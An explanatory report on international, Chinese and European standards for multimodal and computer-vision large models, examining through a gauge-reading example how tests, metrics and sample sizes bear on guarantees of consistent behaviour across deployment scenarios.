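# Standards for Multimodal and Computer-Vision Large Models: Guaranteeing Consistent Behaviour Across Deployment Scenarios

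## What a guarantee of consistent behaviour has to state

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. A computer-vision large model, also called a machine-vision large model, is a large pretrained model for images or video that serves many visual tasks, such as finding objects, tracing their outlines or spotting defects. Both are foundation models in the sense used in *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many later tasks.

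Companies use the same model in many deployment scenarios at once. A deployment scenario is one set of conditions of use: the task, the users, the surroundings, the source of the inputs and the system settings. A buyer who has seen a model pass a test in one scenario may look to a standard for assurance that it will behave the same way in another.

Pressure gauges make a good test case because every reading has a right answer, which a calibrated instrument can supply. Many factories still have dial gauges with no electronic output, so a worker has to write the readings down. Suppose that the worker photographs each dial with a phone instead, and a multimodal model returns the pressure in bar. *MeasureBench*, the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), tests vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on reading measuring instruments. *Lost in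 Motion* (2026) uses videos of industrial gauges, and according to its subtitle, the models "fail the Dynamic Gauges Test".

### What standards do, and who writes them

Standards serve four purposes, and a document that serves one well may not serve the other three. Some standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), sets out a vocabulary for other standards to use. Some prescribe a measurement. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* lists a family of these, including F.748.74 for multimodal models, with metrics such as word error rate (the share of words that are wrong in a transcript) and BLEU (the overlap between a machine's text and a reference text).

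Prescribing how to measure performance does not set the level a product must reach. A gauge reader can be tested correctly, score 60%, and still be useless in a boiler house. Other standards therefore set a requirement, such as a number the product must reach or a function it must have. The fourth kind of work is support for conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets a standard or a law. prEN 18281, Europe's draft standard for computer vision, is being written with the EU's AI Act in mind.

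Four standards bodies matter most here. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations, whose members are national bodies. ITU-T is the standards arm of ITU, and its standards are called Recommendations. ITU's *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (2026) came into force in June, and the counterpart for vision models, ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2026), in August. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 does the European work on AI. SAC/TC 28 is China's national committee for information technology, a field that includes GB/T 45288, the Chinese standard for large models.

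ITU's *Requirements and framework of multimodal generative artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled multi-view transformation* (2025), which is Recommendation F.748.72, covers only that one task, although Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced it as an international standard for multimodal large models. ITU approved it on 14 December 2025, and it is in force. Multi-view transformation means turning what several cameras and other sensors capture into a different view, such as a road junction seen from above. According to ITU's summary, older systems could not fill in parts of a scene hidden behind an object. The Recommendation sets out a framework, use cases and requirements for systems in which a generative model fills those gaps, joins the views and combines data over time.

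A port operator could use such a list of functions to check whether a product has them all, but not to find out how often the system puts a container in the wrong place when a camera fails, or whether that rate is the same in another port. The summary does mention robustness, as a benefit that should follow from using the Recommendation. According to Alibaba Cloud, the text also contains evaluation indicators. These would help by defining what to measure, but a guarantee also needs a threshold and the conditions under which it holds.

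Companies took part in writing F.748.72, as is typical at ITU-T. ITU's work programme lists Intel, China Telecom, China Mobile, State Grid and ZTE as supporting members. Alibaba Cloud is not on that list, but it says that it led the work and that one of the six editors, Liu Yanbin, is from the company.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and consistency

An ISO/IEC specification, TS 5723, gives agreed definitions for three of these words, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses them in its guidance on AI risk. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A gauge reader is accurate if its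 readings are close to the true pressure, reliable if it completes a month of boiler-house rounds without a bad reading, and robust if it still performs in dim light.

A model is consistent if it behaves the same way, within a stated tolerance, across inputs or scenarios that ought to receive the same treatment. This does not depend on whether its outputs are correct.

Standards distinguish these terms less clearly than this suggests. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new technical specification, quotes standard 22989's definition of reliability, "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which makes consistency part of reliability. It also notes that another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, classifies robustness under reliability. ITU lists reliability and robustness as separate requirements in F.748.44, the benchmark part of its series on foundation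 models. Buyers could easily miss the ISO/IEC proposal's warning that the kind of reliability assessment it describes does not establish that outputs are factually correct, safe, or even robust. Two suppliers could each cite a standard when calling a gauge reader "reliable" and mean different things.

A model can be consistent and wrong, as one formula for consistency shows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve metrics for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times and score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.64 if it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them.

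This is deliberate, since the aim was to measure reliability separately from capability. But it means that a gauge reader that always reads half a bar too low, and so always fails, scores 1, the maximum. A second problem is that the formula records only success or failure. If the true pressure is 6 bar and three runs return 2.1, 7.9 and 4.4, all three are failures and the score is again 1, even though the readings are inconsistent.

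Accuracy is not a substitute for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy had clearly improved but reliability had improved only slightly.

### Five things that "the same" can mean

A promise that a model "behaves the same" needs a second half: the same as what? The gauge reader allows at least five comparisons.

The simplest test of consistency is to send the same photograph with the same question twice. The answers can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can add to the variation. Buyers of a multimodal model rarely get deterministic behaviour, although aviation regulators require it of flight-critical software, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

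A second comparison changes the wording of the request. One worker types "What pressure does this gauge show?" and another types "Read the dial", and the answer should be the same. A third comparison changes the modality, so that the model receives a photograph of the gauge in one case and a typed line from a logbook giving the pressure in the other.

A change in physical conditions, such as a different camera, a dirty glass or a low sun, alters the image but not the question. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, treats paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures and mild shifts as parts of one question about robustness. Grouping them is convenient in a survey, but it is risky in a standard because a model can withstand one change and fail under another. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 26 vision-language models. Degrading the quality of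 the images moved scores by less than one point. Placing misleading text inside the images lowered the score of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 75.7 to 56.3 on a scale of 100, and that of GLM-4V-9B, an openly available model, by 30 points, while mPLUG-Owl2 lost barely more than a point.

These models are now old, and their successors may do better. Whatever the figures, a claim of robustness in a standard has to name the change it covers. GPT-4o was robust to blur but not to a maintenance sticker with the wrong number on it next to the dial, so "robust to changes in the image" would have been too broad a claim.

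The last comparison is with another product or another use. The same model may be used in a chat application and a maintenance system, with different instructions and different image compression. The model may also change while the rest of the product stays the same. In an August 2024 outline for the reliability project, ISO/IEC experts describe a system that calls a commercial language model over the internet and always gets the latest version. Newer versions perform better overall, but some updates have broken the system because the model's output no longer had the format that the rest of the software needed. The system's owner does not know when the next failure will come.

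### The guarantee in symbols

All this can go into one statement. Write f for the model, together with its settings, and f(x) for its output on an input x. The guarantee then reads:

For each deployment scenario s in a set S, the guarantee has to state, with confidence 1 − d, that the model's output f(x) is acceptable with probability at least 1 − e when the input x is drawn from s.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the gauge reader |
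|---|---|---|
| S | the set of scenarios that the guarantee covers | twenty named factories, each with a fixed camera, question and model version |
| s | one scenario in the set | factory 7 on its night shift |
| x | an input as it would arise in that scenario | one photograph from the night shift's rounds |
| acceptable | a test of the output that anyone can apply | within 0.1 bar of a calibrated instrument |
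| e | the highest tolerable failure rate | 0.01, or one photograph in a hundred |
| d | the highest tolerable risk that the trial passes a model that misses the target | 0.05 |

The words "for every" matter because the reader can meet the target on average and still miss it in one factory. If it is right on all photographs in nineteen factories and on 80% of them in the twentieth, its average across the twenty factories is 99%.

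It is easy to confuse e, which describes the model, with d, which describes the evidence. If a tester draws photographs independently from one factory and finds no failures, 299 photographs are enough for the values in the table, because a model with a 1% failure rate would get through all 299 without a mistake slightly less than 5% of the time. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the tester needs 2,995. If the 95% confidence is to cover all twenty factories together, the simplest safe method is to divide the 5% risk equally among them, which takes 597 faultless photographs in each factory, or 11,940 in total. Photographs that are not independent, such as 299 pictures of one dial on one afternoon, provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

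If S is simply "any factory", testers cannot visit every member of it. The definition of robustness in TS 5723 uses the phrase "a variety of circumstances", while the one in ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by the software-quality site arc42, uses "under any circumstances". Taken literally, the second puts no limits on S, so nobody could test for it. A standard can list its scenarios, or it can limit the guarantee to most scenarios of a certain type, which testers check by sampling scenarios as well as photographs. Engineers of automated vehicles write down the limits, which they call the operational design domain.

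The formula omits time, although time is part of the definition of reliability. In an example from the ISO/IEC outline that does include time, a business-rule engine in an unnamed banking product had to have an 85% probability of running for 24 hours without failure. Modelling against that target helped find 45 further potential failures, which the developers fixed. The example is an anecdote without data that an outsider could check, but the target has the right form. For a gauge reader, the period would have to end when the supplier changes the model, unless somebody repeats the test.

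### Why a score for each form is not enough

The statement so far is about being right, scenario by scenario. Consistency in the strict sense is about pairs. Call two inputs x and x′ equivalent if they differ in form but ought to receive the same answer, such as two photographs of one gauge, at one pressure, from two angles. The matching guarantee is:

A guarantee of consistent behaviour has to list the kinds of change it covers. For each kind, it has to state with confidence 1 − d that, when two equivalent inputs x and x′ differ by that change, the probability that the model's outputs f(x) and f(x′) agree within a tolerance t is at least 1 − e.

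A program that returns "4 bar" for every photograph satisfies the pair form perfectly, so the pair form cannot replace the first form. The first form does not make the pair form unnecessary either.

Equal accuracy under two wordings of a question does not show how often the wording decides whether the answer is right. A model might answer correctly for 90 of 100 photographs under each wording. If it fails on the same ten photographs both times, the wording never decides whether it is right. If none of the photographs it fails on under one wording are ones it fails on under the other, only 80 get a right answer both times, and for the other 20 the result depends on the wording. If the two sets of failures were independent, the expected number answered correctly both times would be 81.

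A common robustness score hides the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. In the example, the model scores 90/90, a perfect 1, even though it may flip between right and wrong on a fifth of the photographs. The ratio is a sensible summary for many purposes, but a standard that promises consistency has to require testers to record results for each item and report how often the two results for an item agree.

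If each of two forms fails at most a share e of the time, both are right at least 1 − 2e of the time, and no stronger guarantee follows. If five wordings are each right 90% of the time, all five are right at least 50% of the time. Tolerances add up similarly, since two readings that are each within 0.1 bar of the true value can differ by 0.2 bar.

### Which differences count as faults

A guarantee of consistent behaviour should allow a model's output to differ wherever the correct response differs. Two photographs of a gauge taken an hour apart may look almost identical but need different answers because the pressure has dropped. A factory in the United States may want the reading in pounds per square inch, while a German one wants it in bar. A reading of 9 bar should set off an alarm on a line with a limit of 8 bar but not on a line with a limit of 16 bar.

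Some variation does no harm. Two runs may describe a reading in different words, which hardly affects a maintenance log. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time it does a task. Such consistency helps an auditor reconstruct what happened, but they acknowledge that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work and let users leave the measure out of the score.

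Scenarios outside the expected ones are harder to cover. Under NIST's account of robustness, a system should maintain its performance and also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. If a dial is behind fogged glass, for example, the system should return "unreadable" and call for a person. The buyer should want this behaviour even though it differs from what the system does in a clean factory.

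A standard therefore has to say, for each scenario, which parts of the output must stay fixed, which may vary and which must change. The formula expresses this through the definition of "acceptable", which may depend on s, and the pair form through the list of changes that leave two inputs equivalent. Statistics cannot determine either the definition or the list. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgment, which is reasonable because the people who run the boiler house know the consequences of a wrong reading. The standard also has to limit how often a model may answer "unreadable" for dials that a person can read. Otherwise, a model that gives that answer for every photograph could pass the test. A limit that suits a storeroom may be too loose for a boiler.

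## China's national standard for large models

GB/T 45288 is China's national standard for large models. "GB" means national standard and "T" means recommended, so companies can choose whether to follow it. The standard matters for the gauge reader because its drafters plan separate parts for computer-vision and multimodal models, and the published parts contain a test procedure that a buyer could write into a contract.

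According to the introduction to the series, institutions in China and abroad had produced more than a hundred large models and leaderboards, and users could not easily judge the products. A common test helps because buyers can compare suppliers whose models went through the same steps. Whether it can also support a promise of consistent behaviour depends on how many items it has, how they are spread across scenarios, and how testers handle repeated runs.

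### Three published parts and two planned ones

*Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 1* (2025) sets out general requirements for computing resources, tools, data, models, industry applications and service platforms. It defines a large model as a deep-learning model that learns from a large amount of data, has a complex architecture, can handle complex tasks and generalises to some degree. According to a note, such a model generally has at least 100 million parameters. *Part 2* (2025), from the Standardization Administration of China, gives the test procedure. *Part 3* (2025) covers the maturity of services built on large models, such as platforms and custom development. Parts 1 and 2 took effect on 28 February 2025, the day they were published.

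Part 4 is to define computer-vision large models and their functions, and to set technical requirements and test methods for them. Part 5 is to do the same for multimodal models. As of October 2026, publication of either part is unconfirmed. The foreword to Part 2 lists only Parts 1 to 3 as published. In June 2026, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, citing the national standards administration, that China had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025. The report includes the large-model series in that count but does not name its parts. For now, buyers of image models have to work with Part 2.

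A government plan gives some idea of what Part 4 might contain. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other government bodies, sets out how China's AI standards should fit together. Under large models, it lists general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, and service maturity, which correspond to Parts 1 to 3, as well as the evaluation of generated content. Under computer vision, it lists functionality, performance and maintainability. Robustness and reliability are grouped with traceability and ethical review under governance standards.

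This is only a classification, so the drafters of Part 4 could still include robustness tests, or they could leave robustness to a separate governance standard. In the second case, a buyer would need two documents, possibly with different tasks and test images. A supplier could show good accuracy on clean photographs of dials under one standard and good robustness on street scenes under the other, and the buyer would still not know how well the model reads a dial in poor light.

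### How testers apply Part 2

Testers first sort the model by the kinds of data it handles. There are seven types: text, image and audio models, and four multimodal types that combine them. The type determines the tasks, which testers choose from a list of 30 understanding tasks and 16 generation tasks. An image model has to classify still images, trace the outlines of objects and detect objects as its basic tasks. Its enhanced tasks are classifying videos and recognising actions.

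The gauge reader takes a photograph and a question as input, so it belongs with the image-text models, for which the standard lists 20 basic tasks and 14 enhanced ones. Answering questions about a still image is a basic task, while reasoning about charts and judging the relative positions of objects are enhanced. The basic list also includes machine translation and continuing a piece of writing. Such a broad list makes sense for a general model that a company may use for anything, but the boiler-house operator will learn very little from most of the scores.

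The Standardization Administration of China requires at least 200 test items for each capability item, but it is not entirely clear what counts as a capability item. Four abilities are listed under questions about still images: recognising and explaining objects, understanding scenes, judging emotions, and explaining actions. If each counts separately, the task needs at least 800 questions. None of those questions has to be about a measuring instrument, although testers may add other abilities to the list.

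Part 2 requires testers to combine public datasets with their own and to update them regularly. The data must also cover different backgrounds, scenarios and fields, so that they represent different situations of use. This coverage rule is the closest Part 2 comes to addressing the buyer's concern, but it does not specify how many scenarios to include, how to choose them or how many items each one needs. It also does not mention combinations of conditions, such as a dirty dial at night.

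If the product has an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, testers write a program that submits the items in batches. Otherwise, they use the web page or the app. They set up the hardware and software according to the model's manual, run the test three times and report the average as the final result. Part 2 has no step for comparing API results with app results, although the same model may behave differently in the two.

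Testers can have outputs scored by trained people, by a program that compares them with reference answers, or by another large model whose scores people check. Many tasks use accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. According to an annex, accuracy is unreliable when some classes are much more common than others. If 95 out of 100 dials show normal pressure, a program that always returns "normal" is 95% accurate but misses every abnormal reading. For the detection of abnormal behaviour, testers also have to measure the false alarm rate and the response time.

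### Consistency as a score from 1 to 5

In the annex on human scoring, raters give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and then score it on eight dimensions, including consistency. The annex defines consistency as whether the answers agree when testers ask the same question several times. The other seven dimensions are relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, instruction following, truthfulness and harmfulness.

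The scoring table extends this definition. A model scores 5 if its answers stay logically coherent when the same question is asked at different times or in different words. It scores 4 if it sometimes contradicts itself slightly, 3 if it tends to contradict itself in complex reasoning or long conversations, 2 if it may give completely different answers to the same question, and 1 if it is highly unstable.

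This covers two of the comparisons that matter for the gauge reader, repeated questions and changed wording. It also covers whether the model contradicts itself within a conversation, which is useful but a different property. A single score for all three cannot show which one caused a problem. A model that gives identical answers to identical questions but changes its reading when a worker rephrases the request could score a 3, and so could a model with the opposite fault.

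The scale does not cover photographs from a different camera, the same information in another modality, or the same task at another site. The Standardization Administration of China also does not specify how many times to repeat or reword each question. Two laboratories could follow the annex carefully and reach different scores if one asked each question twice and the other asked it ten times, because more repeats give more chances to see a contradiction. The description of a score of 2 for following instructions also includes inconsistent answers to the same question, so raters may penalise the same fault twice.

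Averaging adds to the difficulty because it can hide unstable items. A model that scores 4 on every item has the same average consistency as one that scores 5 on three quarters of the items and 1 on the rest. The second model is highly unstable on a quarter of the items, which may be a nuisance in a writing assistant but is more serious in a boiler house.

The annex is informative, which in a standard means it offers guidance and sets no requirement. In practice, the gauge reader might also never receive a consistency score, because a gauge reading has a right answer that testers can check automatically. They would then report accuracy and not use the eight dimensions.

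### Missing pass marks and missing scenarios

Testers may move on to the enhanced tasks only after the model has passed the basic ones, but Part 2 contains no pass mark. A supplier could say its model passed with 60% of its answers correct, while a stricter laboratory could fail a model with 85%.

There are good reasons not to set one pass threshold for every large model. An accuracy of 85% might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for reading pressure gauges. The threshold therefore has to be set elsewhere, in a contract or an industry standard. The test report should state it, because "tested according to GB/T 45288.2" otherwise means only that someone carried out the steps.

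The standard also doesn't require results for each scenario. The dataset includes the scenarios, but the required result is an average over the whole dataset, which can hide poor results at one factory among good results at many others. Testers can publish results for each factory, and buyers can ask for them, but each result would be based on a much smaller sample.

### What 200 items can show

The uncertainty in an accuracy score depends mainly on the number of independent items. If p is the accuracy and n the number of items, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy and 200 items, the interval extends about 4 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one, but not to separate two models scoring 90% and 92%.

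If the 200 items cover ten scenarios equally, each scenario has 20, and the margin grows to about 13 points. The approximation is poor at that size, since 90 plus 13 is more than 100. An exact calculation for 18 correct answers out of 20 gives an interval from about 68% to 99%. The model could be almost perfect in that scenario or fail on nearly a third of the items.

| Independent items | 95% margin at 90% accuracy | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
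|---|---|---|
| 20 | about ±13 points | 14% |
| 200 | about ±4 points | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | about ±1.3 points | 0.15% |

The last column shows the highest failure rate that is consistent with a perfect score, again with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this bound. Showing that a model fails on at most one photograph in a hundred takes 299 photographs without a failure, so even a perfect result on the minimum number of items is not enough. In a scenario with only 20 items, the failure rate could still be as high as one in seven after a perfect result.

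Small samples also make it hard to say whether a model is consistent across scenarios. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten factories and it is tested on 20 photographs from each, at least one factory will show 80% or less about three times out of four, just by chance. A buyer could reject a model that is equally accurate everywhere because of that one result. A buyer could also miss a real weakness, since a factory where the true accuracy is 70% will show 85% or more in about one test out of nine.

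Testers who want the four-point margin in each of ten factories need about 200 photographs from each, or 2,000 in all. This would be affordable for a gauge-reading model, because an instrument supplies the right answers. It would cost far more for a task in which experts have to write the answers, which may be one reason the standard's minimum is low.

All these figures apply only if testers draw the items at random from the conditions of use. Two hundred pictures from a public collection are not a random sample of the conditions in any particular factory. Some of them may also have been in the model's training data, which would make the score too high. A larger sample from the same collection would not correct this.

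### What an average of three runs hides

Running the test three times is sensible because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Averaging the results makes the final score steadier but discards information about how much the answers varied.

Suppose two models read gauges in photographs. Model A is always right on 90% of the photographs and always wrong on the other 10%. Model B has a 90% chance of being right on each photograph, and each run is independent of the others. Both average 90% over three runs, but Model A reads 90% of the photographs correctly every time, while Model B does so for about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

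| Correct readings of a photograph in three runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 90% | 72.9% |
| Two | 0% | 24.3% |
| One | 0% | 2.7% |
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |

On a test of 200 photographs, Model A gets the same 180 right in all three runs, while Model B gets about 146 right in all three. The totals for each run would give some sign of this difference, since Model A scores 180 every time and Model B might score 177, 184 and 180. However, equal totals are weak evidence of consistency, because a model can get 180 right in each run while failing on different photographs.

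The less consistent model is sometimes the better choice. If Model B's mistakes are independent, a worker can raise its accuracy to about 97% by asking it three times and taking the majority answer, whereas Model A would repeat the same mistakes. But the operator can find out which dials Model A misreads and have a person check those, which wouldn't work for Model B because its mistakes could occur on any dial. The two models therefore need different safeguards, and the operator can't tell which to use from an average accuracy of 90% alone.

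Repeated runs also affect the margin of error. Three runs on 200 photographs produce 600 answers. For Model A, the second and third runs add no new information, so the margin stays at about 4 points, while for Model B all 600 answers add information and the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points. Most real models probably fall between the two, so a tester who treats all 600 answers as independent will tend to overstate the precision of the score.

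A laboratory could fix this without running a longer test, because following Part 2 already gives it three answers for each item. Alongside the average, it could publish the share of items with three, two, one and no correct answers, and the share on which all three answers agree. However, the Standardization Administration of China sets no interval between the runs, so a laboratory may do all three in one afternoon. Runs that close together would reveal random variation but not a change in the model a month later.

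### Stability as a yes-or-no entry

Two other Chinese documents deal with stability or scenarios more directly. One is *Artificial intelligence—Technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained model* (T/ISC 0076-2025), from the Internet Society of China, an industry association. It took effect in April 2025, and the telecom operator China Mobile is listed first among its drafting organisations.

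This standard has an entry for output stability, which gives different request times and parameter settings as examples. That is more specific than anything in the main text of Part 2. A second entry covers disturbed inputs, such as partly hidden images, misspelled text and noisy audio, and a third covers unusual inputs outside the range of the model's normal data. The prescribed result for each is "supported" or "not supported".

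A yes-or-no result works for a function such as keeping a record of model versions, but stability is a matter of degree. A tester would need to know what range of conditions to cover, how many photographs to use and how large a loss of accuracy still counts as support, and the Internet Society of China specifies none of these. In the *REVAL* tests, misleading text in images lowered one model's score by 30 points and another's by barely one. Two testers with different ideas of an acceptable loss could mark both models as "supported". The standard does have one numerical measure in this area, the share of deliberate attacks that succeed.

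The standard also defines a scenario as the specific environment and context in which a company uses a large model. Its examples are recommendation systems, automated driving and question answering, so a scenario is a type of application, and twenty factories that use the gauge reader could all count as one. The definition can help a buyer judge whether a model suits customer service at all, but it does little to help them get the same service in every region.

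An annex to the standard includes a worked example of a test for a telecom company's customer service. In the first task, the model recognises what a customer wants, and it gets 1,150 of 1,352 items right, or 85%. In the second, it sorts enquiries by business area and scores 93%. Experts weight the tasks 0.6 and 0.4, so the overall score for the scenario is 88.2.

The sample for the first task is large enough to give a margin of error of about 2 points, so this part of the example is more informative than the minimum test in Part 2. Like any average, the weighted total can hide a weak result. A model with 100% on the first task and 70.5% on the second would also score 88.2. The annex prints both task results beside the total, which is good practice, and testers could also report results for each factory or camera.

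### A penalty for uneven results

The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), or DB11/T 2520-2026, tries to account for uneven performance in the score itself. This local standard has applied since 1 September 2026 and covers AI systems that have to understand a home from images and carry out household tasks. It defines a home as including people and pets that move around, light that changes between day and night, and objects that someone has moved.

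The system receives tasks from several categories, some of which it should carry out and some of which are irrelevant and should be ignored. Testers calculate its accuracy in each category and then the score for task generalisation:

T = m − λs

Here m is the mean accuracy over the categories, s is the standard deviation across categories, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two systems have the same mean, the one with more even results scores higher. Neither Part 2 nor the Internet Society of China's standard has a rule like this.

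A worked example in the annex compares two multimodal models on eight tasks in a virtual home, including packing a suitcase, building with blocks and choosing a gift. The first model's accuracy ranges from 13% for the blocks to 55% for the suitcase. Its mean is 29.9% and its standard deviation is 12.7 points, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.172. The second model's accuracy varies less across tasks, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, but its mean is only 20.4%, so it scores lower, at 0.108.

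The choice of λ has a large effect on the score. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation suggests a value between 0.5 and 2. Across that range, the first model's score falls from 0.235 to 0.045 on identical results. The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 100% in half of the categories and 60% in the others, while another scores 75% and 65%. With λ = 0.5, the more uneven model ranks higher, at 70 to 67.5. With λ = 1, it ranks lower, at 60 to 65. Scores from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same value of λ.

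The penalty also mixes unevenness in the model with differences in task difficulty. The annex includes results for children, who score 50% on cleaning a room and 88% on a jigsaw puzzle. The standard deviation of their scores is 12.1 points, nearly the same as the first model's. Some tasks are harder than others even for a system that behaves the same way every time, so the similar figures don't show that the children are as unreliable as the model. To isolate the effect of the surroundings, testers would have to repeat one task in several homes and calculate the standard deviation across the homes.

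Chance also adds to the penalty, and the standard sets no minimum number of tasks per category. With 20 tasks in each, a model whose true accuracy is 90% in every category will typically show a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points from chance alone, and lose that many points when λ = 1. The same model will tend to score higher at a laboratory that runs more tasks.

A high score also does not rule out a bad result in one place. The earlier gauge reader averaged 99% over twenty factories but reached only 80% in one of them, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. With λ = 1, it scores 94.6. A model with 94% accuracy in all twenty factories scores 94.0 and ranks lower, although its worst factory is 14 points better. A buyer who needs a minimum level in every factory has to ask for the lowest result and the number of photographs it is based on.

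## Europe's draft standard for computer vision and the AI Act

Unlike GB/T 45288, which is voluntary, the EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules for products apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

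This wording mainly concerns consistency over time. A gauge-reading system that is right on 98% of photographs in January must stay near that level in December. Article 15 does not expressly require the same accuracy in every factory, or the same reading for two photographs of one dial. A provider might argue that 98% every month is consistent even if the errors have moved from one factory to another. The duty of robustness could cover some of these differences. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. It is still unclear which disruptions count and how much accuracy a system may lose.

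The Act does not put a number on "appropriate" either. The lawmakers' explanation, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. They must also describe the metrics in the technical documentation, as the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out. The buyer of a high-risk gauge reader will therefore get an accuracy figure, but needs a standard to know how the provider arrived at it.

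### When a gauge reader is high-risk

Whether Article 15 applies to a gauge reader depends on its job. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger their health and safety. AI used only for convenience, automation or non-safety quality control does not qualify. A reader that triggers the boiler's alarm would probably count as a safety component, but one that fills in a maintenance log probably would not.

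A safety component is high-risk only if it qualifies under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. It qualifies under Annex I if the product is covered by one of the EU laws listed there, such as the law on pressure equipment, and requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of heating, so a reader in a district-heating plant might qualify that way. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that new draft Commission guidelines on classification coincided with the final text of the Omnibus.

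The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, writes the draft, and national standards bodies collect comments in a public enquiry before a formal vote. The Commission can then cite the published standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

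This is called the presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way has to persuade the assessor that its method is good enough. Following the standard may also save the cost of an outside assessor. Some product laws let a maker choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, and the Omnibus keeps that choice for products that contain high-risk AI. An authority can still challenge a particular system, so the presumption does not prove that the system works.

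Late standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026. For the uses in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a gauge reader before the new requirements apply to it, the provider may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A factory that buys a reader in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first came on the market.

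### What the computer-vision draft measures

JTC 21's draft European standard for image systems is prEN 18281, *Artificial Intelligence – Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*. Its enquiry began on 19 March 2026, and its catalogue entry lists March 2027 as the planned publication date and "not harmonized" as its status. Publication alone will not create a presumption of conformity.

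It is also unclear whether prEN 18281 will itself ever provide a legal link to the AI Act. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft on quality management for the Act, has an Annex ZA that sets out its relationship with EU legislation. The contents page of prEN 18281 lists no such annex, although the Commission requested the work. The methods in prEN 18281 might support another standard that has this link, or the drafters might add the annex later.

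The draft runs to 56 pages. Clause 6 has 39 entries on evaluation methods, from accuracy to measures of how well a program follows several moving objects. Clause 7 matches methods to tasks. The draft covers only automated methods. The drafters reject a single metric for every system because success in finding an object differs from success in generating a realistic picture.

The choice of metric matters even for a single number such as a pressure. Suppose reader A is 0.1 bar too high on every one of 100 photographs, while reader B is exactly right on 99 and wrong by 5 bar on the last. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, is 0.1 bar for A and 0.05 bar for B. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 0.1 bar for A and 0.5 bar for B. An operator who fears a single large mistake should prefer A, even though B has the lower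 mean absolute error. prEN 18281 contains both metrics.

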